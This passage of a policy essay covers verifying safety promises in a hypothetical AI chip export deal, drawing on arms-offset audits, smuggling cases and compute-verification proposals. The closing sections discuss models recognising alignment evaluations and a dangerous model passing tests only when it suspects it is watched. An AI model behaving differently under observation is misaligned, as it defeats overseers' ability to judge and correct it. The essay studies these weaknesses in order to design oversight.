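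Next the official applies any multiplier. If the seller spent $10 million training engineers and the buyer triples the credit for training, the seller earns $30 million in credit. The seller may also have banked credits, which some governments grant for work a company did in the country before the sale. If it has $20 million in banked credits, its total credit reaches $74 million and it still owes $26 million, though the country has received only $34 million of new work. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that because of multipliers and banked credits, the work a seller actually does may be worth more or less than the percentage in its contract.

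A multiplier can be honest, and some buyers also set multipliers below one to discourage work they don't want. Choosing the number is hard, though, because a seller looks for the lowest cost per dollar of credit. Suppose buying local parts costs a seller an extra 10 cents per dollar of credit, since it needed parts anyway, while handing over valuable technology costs it 60 cents per dollar of the technology's value. With a multiplier of three, technology costs 20 cents per dollar of credit, still twice as much as parts. The multiplier would have to exceed six before technology became cheaper, and by then less than $17 million of technology would meet the entire $100 million obligation.

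India may have had this problem. Its rules allow multipliers of up to four, but according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, a parliamentary committee found in July 2026 that the multipliers had yet to produce significant results. The committee wants a single multiplier of two for key technologies and none for anything else. That would make the count more accurate, but on its own it would probably attract even less technology.

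### Why both sides may prefer a generous count

Officials who review offset claims, like the sellers who make them, have an interest in a generous count, even though the officials represent the side that loses the work. Governments often justify an expensive arms purchase by pointing to the offsets, so rejecting claims means admitting that the purchase was a worse bargain than they had announced. In 1999 a team from South Africa's finance ministry calculated that the country would lose 138,000 jobs from a large arms package if the sellers didn't substantially fulfill their offsets. Anyone who approved the purchase after that warning had a strong reason to find the offsets fulfilled.

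Rejecting a claim is also more work than approving it, which takes only a signature. To reject it, the official has to value unfamiliar technology, argue with a supplier the armed forces depend on and defend the decision to superiors.

Some officials profit personally from inflated offset values. Goodman treats complex, vague and hidden valuation rules as one of three main corruption risks in offsets, along with secretive high-level negotiations and the use of intermediaries. An inflated valuation can pay for a bribe. For example, a seller could pay $2 million for a market study to a consultancy owned by a minister's cousin, and the ministry could credit the study at $20 million. The seller would avoid $18 million of other work, the minister's family would have the money, and an auditor would find an invoice and a study on file.

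The World Peace Foundation reports that indirect offsets are considered more prone to corruption, though direct ones carry high risks too. One reason may be that a direct offset usually has a customer who needs it to work. A jet maker that orders wing panels from a local factory would soon notice if the factory existed only on paper, but hardly anyone will miss a market study. Indian investigators have accused brokers involved in a purchase of AgustaWestland helicopters of inventing offset projects to hide bribes. (Italian courts acquitted two of the company's former executives of corruption in the same sale.)

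In an AI deal, nobody inside the data center would notice if a research grant, a conference sponsorship or a consultancy contract bought nothing.

### What American averages leave out

American arms companies report both the actual value of their offset transactions and the credit they received for them. In 2008, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they received $4.71 billion of credit for transactions worth $3.23 billion, a gap of 46 percent. In 2015 they received $5.3 billion for transactions worth $5.0 billion, a gap of about 5 percent. The bureau's later study gives totals for 1993 to 2015 of $88.8 billion in credit and $75.6 billion in actual value, a gap of 18 percent. Within that period, the gap was widest in 2008.

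Average inflation is modest, but it comes from a small number of transactions. Only 74 of the 628 transactions in 2008 had a multiplier. If those 74 were of average size and accounted for all the extra credit, their multiplier averaged nearly five. In 2015, 43 of 651 transactions had a multiplier above one, and the same calculation gives an average of a little under two. Either average could reflect one extreme case. For example, a single $30 million project credited at ten times its value would explain almost all of the extra credit in 2015.

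The figures also leave out any inflation that happens before the multiplier is applied. The bureau defines actual value as market value, which is fairly easy to establish for machine parts, but a design that nobody else has bought has no market price. If a seller values an obsolete design at $50 million and the buyer credits it at $50 million, the two columns match and show no inflation.

### India's audit

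India has required offsets on large defense imports since 2005. In September 2020, its national auditor reported that by March 2018 foreign sellers had signed 46 offset contracts worth 66,427 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or roughly $9 billion (Mathew 2020, *Defence offset policy performance dismal*). The sellers had claimed credit for 11,396 crore. The defense ministry had accepted 48 percent of that, or 5,457 crore, and had rejected most of the rest for breaking the contracts or the procurement rules.

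The auditor also checked claims worth 2,711 crore under 17 of the contracts in detail, of which the ministry had accepted 410 crore, or 15 percent. Many claims lacked basic proof of a transaction, such as a shipping bill. Missing papers don't prove that a seller did no work, but a seller that expects a strict count has good reason to keep its records. The 15 percent probably isn't typical of the program, since the overall acceptance rate was more than three times as high.

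The auditor found no case in which a foreign seller had transferred high technology to Indian industry. Direct purchases of Indian goods and services made up 90 percent of the offsets by value. Dassault Aviation and the missile maker MBDA initially proposed to meet 30 percent of their offset obligation for 36 Rafale fighters by offering high technology to India's defense research agency. The agency wanted help with a jet engine, but at the time of the audit the seller had not confirmed that it would provide any.

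Strict checking of claims can't make up for weak rules about what counts, because a seller can produce perfect paperwork for something that shouldn't earn credit. In an earlier audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined 16 offset contracts worth ₹18,445 crore. Five of them, worth ₹3,410 crore, gave credit for ready-built equipment to which the Indian partners had added no value, contrary to the procurement rules.

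The headline numbers are somewhat unfair to the sellers, who had until 2024 to finish. Only 19,223 crore of the 66,427 crore promised had fallen due by December 2018, according to ThePrint's *CAG report flags vendors’ ‘dilly-dallying’ on offsets deals, cites Rafale as example*. Sellers had claimed 59 percent of the amount due. The ministry had accepted 28 percent of it, which was just 8 percent of the total promised. Anyone quoting a completion rate therefore needs to say whether it covers everything promised or only what was due.

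Part of the shortfall was the ministry's own doing. NewsClick's *CAG Report on Defence Offsets Policy Reveals Failures on All Fronts* recounts that Boeing had claimed 90 percent of its offsets on a contract for patrol aircraft, but the ministry had verified only 6 percent. The ministry conceded that no technology had arrived, but pointed out that sellers chose their own projects. That helps explain the failure, but the ministry's own rules gave sellers that choice.

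The companies disputed that they were evading their promises. Dassault told NDTV that the pandemic had slowed it down but that it would eventually meet its obligation. Safran, which makes the Rafale's engines, had said earlier in 2020 that it remained committed to the technology transfer and had restarted talks after a disagreement over price.

Sellers have since claimed much more. A minister told parliament in August 2022 that claims had reached 82 percent of a $6.83 billion commitment, according to Business Standard. By December 2025 India had 56 offset contracts worth $13.2 billion. South Asian Herald's *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul* reports that sellers had claimed $9.45 billion, or 94 percent, of the $10.02 billion then due. The ministry credits offsets with helping build skills in titanium forging, precision machining and aircraft structures. Technology transfer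 remained the weakest part of the program, with seven proposals under examination.

In The Wire's *PAC's retrospective examination of defence offsets seems odd*, Amit Cowshish, a former financial adviser at the ministry, uses similar figures to defend the sellers. Officials had audited 78.4 percent of the claims, and he attributes the remaining delays more to slow administration than to sellers breaking their promises. That is plausible, but the 78.4 percent includes claims that officials rejected. The figures show that sellers now file their claims roughly on time, but not how much of the claimed work was any good.

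The parliamentary committee reported a much worse figure for the same month, with about 45 percent of obligations unfulfilled. The two accounts are probably consistent, because about $3.2 billion was not yet due, $0.6 billion was due but unclaimed, and a little over $2 billion was awaiting audit, together about 44 percent of the $13.2 billion total. The committee also complained of incorrect claims and slow verification, so the problems of 2018 had not disappeared.

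India may soon stop demanding offsets. The ministry told the committee that it planned to restrict them largely to advanced technology and aircraft maintenance. Yet Cowshish notes that the ministry has signed no new offset contract in five years, and that the draft procurement rules it published in February 2026 contain no offset guidelines.

### South Africa's package deals

South African officials credited sellers far more generously. The arms package that had worried the finance ministry's team included fighter jets, helicopters, frigates and submarines, and the sellers promised investment and trade in return. The trade department later audited the results, and its minister presented the report to parliament. According to the news site IOL, the arms companies had invested less than 6 billion rand, but officials had credited them with 110 billion.

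This suggests that officials credited more than 18 rand for every rand invested. But the auditors extrapolated from a sample of projects, and part of the gap arises because companies could also earn credit from local sales and exports. Even so, the auditors found multipliers of 10 and even 20 on some projects.

The original rules had banned multipliers. In Lawyers for Human Rights' *Erwin’s arms deal offset flop*, the researcher Paul Holden writes that a company was supposed to earn one credit for each dollar or euro of investment, local sales or net exports. About a year later, the committee that ran the program began agreeing to "package deals" that gave much more credit. Bizcommunity reports that the aim was to encourage investment in areas that didn't immediately attract it, which is a good reason to use a multiplier. But the sellers had already won their contracts, so no rival bidder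 was offering to do the same work for less credit.

Alec Erwin, the minister responsible for the program, later told a public inquiry that the policy "was not a total success". Corruption Watch's *Belief in offsets was naive* contrasts this admission with the audit's figures. But the inquiry, led by Judge Willie Seriti, concluded that the sellers had substantially met their offset commitments, as Engineering News' *Zuma says Arms Deal commission found no evidence of bribery* reports.

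That conclusion now carries little weight. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Arms deal report fails to settle matter of corruption in arms procurement* (2016) reports the view of the campaign group Corruption Watch that the proceedings were thoroughly flawed, and a South African court set the findings aside in 2019. The disagreement still shows how much depends on the unit of account, because the sellers could honestly be said to have performed when measured by credits but not by money invested.

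### Scoring AI companies on their promises

Outsiders have begun to score AI companies on their safety promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies first made to the Biden administration in 2023, which cover subjects such as testing models, protecting weights and labeling AI-generated content. The scores come from applying a detailed rubric to what each company had publicly disclosed about its behavior.

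OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 54 percent in the published version of the study and 52 percent in an earlier one. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that a company published nothing the rubric could reward. The company might still have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. A company can also earn points for a well-written policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues had to rely on disclosure because they had no right to enter companies' offices. A grantor can demand that right as a term of the deal, so it has less excuse for accepting publication in place of performance.

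The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, has experts grade companies for its *AI Safety Index* instead of using a checklist. For the July 2025 edition, the panel graded seven companies using evidence on 33 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. It is easier to detect an empty policy with expert graders than with a checklist, but a company that loses chips because of its grade will want to know exactly why it didn't get a higher one.

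Both studies combine different duties into one overall result, which is fine for comparing companies but dangerous in a contract. If a grantor required an average of 70 percent across eight equally weighted duties, a company could pass by scoring 80 percent on seven of them and zero on protecting model weights.

### When ordinary work counts as safety

High scores also don't show that a promise changed anything. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for dangerous behavior before releasing it in March 2023. Four months later, it promised the White House to test its models this way. OpenAI deserves credit for the GPT-4 testing, but the promise didn't cause it. Another of the eight commitments was to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as curing cancer, which is much how most AI companies would describe their ordinary business.

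Technical results can mislead in a similar way. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined dozens of language models' scores on common tests of general ability into a single measure, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety tests followed it. Scores on many of the safety tests followed it closely, including those on a well-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A developer that trained a bigger model could therefore report progress on safety without doing any safety work.

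A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. But if more capable models automatically do better on a test, a grantor that gives credit for higher scores would be rewarding the company for using its new chips. The grantor should either choose tests without this link or give credit only for improvement beyond what the model's general ability would predict.

Security spending is harder to classify. A fence around a data center protects both model weights and $625 million of chips that the company's insurers would want guarded anyway. Engineers who build a system for halting models may also use it to fix ordinary faults. In such cases there may be no correct figure, so before the work begins, the two sides should agree on what share of the money to count as safety spending.

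### The imagined deal's ledger for one year

Suppose the grantor had turned the imagined data-center company's duties into a single obligation to earn $60 million of safety credit a year, and tripled the credit for outside testing because testers are scarce. At the end of the first year, the company submits this ledger.

| Activity claimed | Money spent | Multiplier | Credit | New safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
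| New testing of models by outsiders | $10 million | 3 | $30 million | $10 million |
| Guards, access controls and monitoring already in the budget | $20 million | 1 | $20 million | None |
| Sponsoring and attending AI safety conferences | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | None |
| Total | $40 million | | $60 million | $10 million |

The company has met its obligation on paper with $10 million of new safety work. It could have done so without lying, since the testers came, the guards are on duty, and the hotel bills have receipts. Each entry is also defensible, because guards protect weights and people learn things at conferences. But the company would have paid the guards without the deal, and the conferences don't make any model in the data center safer.

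A grantor that published only actual and credited values, as the American offset reports do, would report $40 million in actual value and $60 million in credited value. The credited value is 50 percent higher, which is close to the American figure for 2008 and might not alarm anyone. Yet five-sixths of the credit represents no new safety work, because most of the inflation came from the choice of what to count.

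The single total also lets the company use credit from one duty to cover another. Under the budget for the five duties drafted earlier, testing should cost $12 million a year and protecting weights $30 million. The company has spent less than planned on testing, but the multiplier still gives it enough spare credit to skip the halting system, the training records and the incident reports. If it files the same ledger every year, by the end of the deal it will have earned $240 million of credit for $40 million of new safety work.

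### Rules for a more honest ledger

The most useful rule is to keep a separate account for each duty and allow no transfers between them. Ten million dollars of testing could then count only toward the testing duty, whatever the multiplier. Within each account, spending should be only supporting evidence that the company has done what the clause requires, so a company that builds a good halting system for $5 million instead of $8 million has done nothing wrong.

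To avoid crediting existing work as new, the grantor needs a baseline estimate of what the company would spend without the deal. The hypothetical data center is new and has no past accounts, so the grantor could use the security budget that the company gave its lenders and insurers before anyone discussed safety conditions. A budget prepared for the negotiation would be much less reliable.

But a strict baseline can be unfair to careful companies. If one company already spends $20 million on good security and a rival spends nothing, demanding $60 million of new work from both would punish the first for acting early. A better rule would require the same level of protection from both and let each count what it already has. The grantor should then announce only $40 million of new safety work from the first company, and use that figure to decide how many chips to offer.

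Multipliers are mostly unnecessary in a safety deal, because a grantor that wants more testing can require it. If the grantor still uses a multiplier, it should fix the number before signing, publish it, and cap the share of an obligation that multiplied credit can satisfy, perhaps at a quarter. Any later increase should need approval from someone outside the office that runs the deal, since South Africa's multipliers were added in renegotiation after the sellers had won the contracts.

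The agreement should list the activities that earn credit and exclude conferences, sponsorship, donations and general research grants. Some of these may be worthwhile, and the company can still pay for them. If the grantor wants a grant to count, it should choose the recipient by open competition and publish who received the money, so that any payment to a minister's relative would be visible.

Work a company did before signing should not count toward its duties. If it exceeds a duty one year, it might carry the surplus into the next, but only toward the same duty and only if the work still protects something. Extra work on a fence could qualify because it lasts for years, but an extra test of a model the company has since replaced would not.

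India's backlog shows that both sides need deadlines. The company could have 30 days after the end of each quarter to file its claims with invoices, test reports and staff records, and the grantor could then have 60 days to accept or reject them with reasons. If the grantor misses its deadline, the company should get provisional credit, because automatic rejection would punish it for the officials' delay. An auditor should still be able to reverse that credit within two years, since automatic final approval would reward officials for doing nothing.

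The auditor can save effort by checking a random sample of claims and applying the result to all of them. If 15 percent of the sampled value still had no support after the company had a chance to supply missing papers, the company would lose 15 percent of the year's credit in that account. This gives it a reason to document every claim, because it can't know which ones the auditor will draw. The sample has to be random because an auditor who picks the most suspicious claims will find more fraud, but can't fairly apply the failure rate to the rest.

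The official who negotiated the deal should not approve the credits, because rejecting them would make their own deal look bad. A separate office could approve them instead, with the national auditor free to reopen any decision. That office would need people who can tell a serious model test from a superficial one. Hiring five specialists at $200,000 each would cost the grantor $1 million a year, a small sum for checking $60 million of claimed safety work.

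Under these rules, the company would earn $10 million of testing credit in its first year, $2 million less than the budget planned for that duty. The guards would count toward the required level of protection but not as new work, and the conferences would earn no credit. The grantor would know all this before licensing the second batch of 25,000 chips.

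## Checking whether the promises are kept

Before licensing the second batch of 25,000 chips, the grantor in the imagined deal has to find out what the company did with the first. Inspectors can locate the chips in about a day, but no amount of access currently lets them establish whether a model trained on those chips is safe. The table lists the questions from easiest to hardest, with rough staffing guesses for a data center of 25,000 chips.

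| Question | Method | Access needed | Cost or staffing | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Visits, serial numbers, location signals | Server rooms and export papers | Four inspectors for a day per visit | Owners can move chips after the visit |
| Who rents them? | Contracts, payments, ownership records | Customer files | About three financial investigators | Shell companies hide the real customer |
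| What do they compute? | Job logs, power readings, repeating samples of the work | Logs, and a computer both sides trust | About 1 percent of the computing under inspection | Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet |
| How did the company test a model? | Test records, repeat tests | The model and the staff who tested it | Several specialists for weeks per model | Weak tests, or tests of the wrong version |
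| Is the model safe? | Tests, monitoring of real use | The model, its reasoning and its usage records | Unknown | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |

### Where the chips are

Export officials rely mostly on end-use checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment, when the bureau could still have kept the goods from an unreliable buyer. A deal with yearly batches handles this better, because officials check one batch before deciding on the next.

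Those 1,840 checks covered every kind of controlled product, and the bureau processed about 17 license applications for each check. Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist noted in the CNAS study *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026.

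Counting the chips takes little time. If each server holds eight chips, the imagined company's first batch fills 3,125 servers. Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the export papers and ask to see those machines. If the company had sold 5 percent of its servers, inspectors who asked to see 60 would find at least one missing 95 percent of the time. To detect a loss of 1 percent with the same confidence, they would need to see about 300. At five minutes per server, four inspectors could check that many in a day.

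But a visit shows only where the chips are that day. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that smugglers in some schemes took the processors out of the servers after an inspection. In a Digitimes article, Chang relays an allegation that shell companies in Southeast Asia assembled entire data centers for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The smugglers supposedly waited until the sites had passed audits by Nvidia's partners, then took the servers apart and carried the chips out in suitcases. Nvidia said it had no concrete evidence of this. Whether or not this happened, the obvious precaution is for inspectors to return unannounced.

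The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports under a program called Blue Lantern. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and judged 27 percent unfavorable. The most common reason was refusal to cooperate, which occurred in 55 cases, up from 32 the year before. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed.

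These figures don't show how often arms are diverted, because officials choose many of the cases they check using a watch list of about 295,000 names. The regional figures are even less reliable. In South and Central Asia, the share of checks with unfavorable results rose from about 17 percent to 50 percent, but officials began only about 16 checks there.

The number of refusals is the most useful figure for someone drafting a chip deal, because about one closed case in six was a refusal. If a refusal counted only as missing information, a company with something to hide would always refuse, so the agreement should count a refused visit as a failed one.

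Location signals can help check where chips are in the months between visits. Like the chip features Burga proposed, they work by timing a message between the chip and a trusted server nearby. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the imagined company will eventually own.

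A smuggler could defeat location signals by copying the chip's secret key to a device at the approved site, or by unplugging the chip. The signals therefore need tamper-resistant hardware and a rule for chips that stop reporting. For instance, a chip that hasn't reported for two weeks could count as missing until the company shows it to an inspector.

### The Chip Security Act and the scale of smuggling

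Congress may soon require chipmakers to build in some means of detecting diversion. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement on exported AI chips. Location signals are only one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version a House committee passed in March 2026 as letting the department choose among about four methods, including on-site audits. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a company's own attestation could also be enough.

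Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give a company time to move incriminating equipment. The objection is good, and the department could address it in its regulations without waiting for Congress to change the text.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But two weeks later Nvidia began requiring some customers to use its own location software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

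As of early December 2026, the bill was not law, but negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of chip bills in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or about 540 chips at $25,000 each.

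C4ADS counted only the shipments it could find, so its figure is a minimum. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charge is true, that scheme was nearly 190 times as large as everything C4ADS traced. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

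### Who rents the chips

A forbidden customer can use a chip over the internet without the chip leaving the approved building. At the same hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes exporters responsible for finding out about such customers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

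An inspector would start with the company's contracts and check that the chip-hours it sold, plus those it used itself, add up to what the chips could supply. The inspector would then pick customers and trace who owns them and whose bank account their payments come from. This work suits financial investigators more than engineers. Three investigators at $200,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, and they would need the company's customer files and access to company registers in several countries.

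The investigators could concentrate on the large customers. In its first year the imagined company rents out 12,500 chips, so it can have at most 16 customers with more than 760 chips each, which is roughly where the November rule starts to apply. But one buyer could split an order among several companies, so the investigators would also have to look for shared owners, addresses and payment accounts among the smaller customers.

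Searches for a customer's owners often end at a shell company in a country with a closed register. An honest customer can resell computing to somebody else. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and routed them through uncredentialed companies. The same method would work for rentals, so the imagined company should have to ban resale unless the reseller accepts the same checks, and refuse any large customer that won't identify its owners.

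### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to press reports. Nvidia and several governments have looked into the company, but it is still unclear whether any of its chips went where they weren't allowed.

Official statements establish some of the facts in the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

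Since February 2025, Singapore's police and customs have been investigating suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over those declarations, but warned the executive for knowingly giving them inaccurate information. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

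On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, along with six other companies in the region. Suppliers now need a license to send them any item covered by American export rules, and the department will normally refuse to grant one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion and doesn't say that any diversion occurred.

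AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that American authorities allege Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Tom's Hardware reports that in late 2024 American inspectors in Malaysia found servers sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running. Officials had also noticed that the company imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Both findings are suspicious, but servers can also sit in crates while a building waits for power.

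Megaspeed denies breaking any law. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia said it had inspected the company's data centers several times and every chip was there, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's trade ministry has also visited sites that a Megaspeed affiliate uses. But the ministry says these visits were routine and did not clear anyone (Tan 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

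These accounts could all be true at once. A complete count on one date doesn't show where the chips were a year earlier, or who was using them. To settle such a dispute, an investigator needs a dated record of each serial number from delivery onward, and customer records for the same period. The imagined company should start keeping both when its first chip arrives, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them after an accusation.

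The American and Singaporean governments also worked separately for too long. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, when American officials came to inspect. By then, Singapore's police had been investigating for four months, and the US Commerce Department had been investigating since the previous year.

### What the chips compute

The promise to report large training runs is harder to check, because a training run and a rental business can use identical chips in the same room. An electricity meter shows whether the chips are busy, and the company can't easily falsify the readings if the inspector installed the meter on the supply. Network traffic shows somewhat more, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data almost constantly, while answering customers' questions usually takes much smaller groups of chips.

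To learn exactly what a computing job was, an inspector would ordinarily have to see the code, the data and the model's weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore designed methods in which a trusted computer examines this material and shows the inspector only the result.

In one such method, the company saves copies of the model throughout the run and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, and of the data and code. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the files, but if the company later substitutes a different file, the fingerprint won't match. The inspector then picks short stretches of the run at random. A computer in the company's building, which both sides have examined, repeats each stretch from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next. If a tenth of the stretches were false, a sample of 44 would have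 a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one.

Suppose the inspector repeats 1 percent of all training, and computing costs $2 per chip-hour. In the first year, when the imagined company trains on 12,500 chips, the repeated training would cost about $2.2 million. Once all 100,000 chips have arrived and the company trains on 50,000, it would cost about $8.8 million a year, more than the $6 million the deal allows for training records. The inspector would then have to take a smaller sample or check only the largest runs.

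The method has two serious weaknesses. First, repeating a computation on AI chips often gives a slightly different result, because the chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest company might be able to hide something within them. Second, repetition checks only the runs the company has declared. To rule out a secret run, the inspector must know how many chips there are and show that the declared work kept them busy.

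*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The paper concludes that governments could eventually use these layers to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

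Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor to monitor it. This processor could confirm that a run stayed under an agreed limit without revealing anything else about the run, or could even stop it. The design would be open so that both governments could check it for hidden functions. Someone would still have to show that the enclosure can withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and the device would not cover chips already in use.

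The job logs and audits in Dean and Larsen's plan need much less new hardware. But their 6 percent error, applied to 100,000 chips, equals the work of 6,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two months at the speed assumed earlier.

For the first years of the imagined deal, the grantor will probably have to make do with monthly logs, its own electricity meters, some network monitoring, and interviews with engineers. A large secret training run needs many people to keep quiet, so a reward for reporting one might be better value than any of the equipment. But engineers at a state-backed company may face prison for talking to a foreign government, so the host country would have to agree to protect them.

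### How the company tested a model

Checking that a test took place is fairly easy. The inspector reads the plan, the results and a sample of the model's answers, and asks the testers what they were allowed to do. The imagined deal sets aside $12 million a year for outside testing, which gives the grantor two teams that were present at the tests and don't have to rely on the company's account of them.

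A common problem is that the company tests one version of a model and uses another. Developers keep adjusting a model after its main training, and they may loosen its safeguards or connect it to new tools. The testers can take a fingerprint of the weights they examined, and an inspector can later compare it with the fingerprint of the copy on the company's servers. But even a trivial update changes the fingerprint completely, so the inspector can't tell from a mismatch how much the model has changed. The agreement therefore has to say which changes require a new test, such as further training above a certain amount or access to new tools, and require the company to log all other changes.

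It is much harder to judge whether a test was any good. Testers who have two weeks and no access to the model's reasoning may miss an ability that a determined user finds in a month. The inspector can look for signs of a serious attempt, such as the time spent, the techniques tried, and whether the testers could switch off safeguards that hide the model's abilities. A second team can also repeat part of the work. If it finds abilities that the first team missed, the grantor learns how thorough the first team was, as well as what the model can do.

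Few people can do this work, and most of them work or have worked for AI companies. The five specialists suggested earlier for approving credits could read test reports, but they couldn't also run the tests.

### Whether the model is safe

Even a well-run test is weak evidence of safety if the model can tell that it is in one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports a striking case in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one evaluation of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

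The finding makes good behavior in the test harder to interpret, because a model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since a well-behaved model may also detect that a situation looks artificial.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safe model passes 99 percent of the time, while a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 40 percent of the time. If an inspector initially thinks the two are equally likely, one pass should raise the estimated chance that the model is safe from 50 percent to 71 percent, and ten passes should make the inspector almost certain. Now suppose the dangerous model recognizes the test 96 percent of the time and always passes when it does. One pass then raises the estimate to just over 50 percent,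 and ten passes raise it to only 54 percent.

The tests are still worth running because a failure is very informative. If a model misbehaves even when it suspects it is being watched, the grantor has good reason to stop. Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar asymmetry. Solving a hard problem shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may be unable to solve it or may not be trying.

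More realistic tests help, but developers have to keep improving them as models get better at detecting tests. Inspectors can also study how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. This requires access to customers' conversations, though, and serious misbehavior may be too rare to appear in a sample. Researchers are learning to interpret some of what happens inside a model, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to base a contract on.

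A grantor therefore shouldn't make a batch of chips depend on a finding that a model is safe. It can instead ask for measures that would limit the damage from an unsafe model, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and the halting drills described earlier. An inspector can check all of these without knowing the model's intentions.

### Who should do the inspecting

The grantor's own officials have the most direct interest in whether the promises are kept, and they need no persuading to report what they find. But they may be too lenient when their government wants to protect a profitable sale or improving diplomatic relations, and in some deals its treasury takes a share of the revenue. They may also be too strict when their government wants an excuse to stop deliveries. The company will worry that the officials will pass what they learn to its American competitors, which is a reasonable worry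 when the building they inspect holds model weights.

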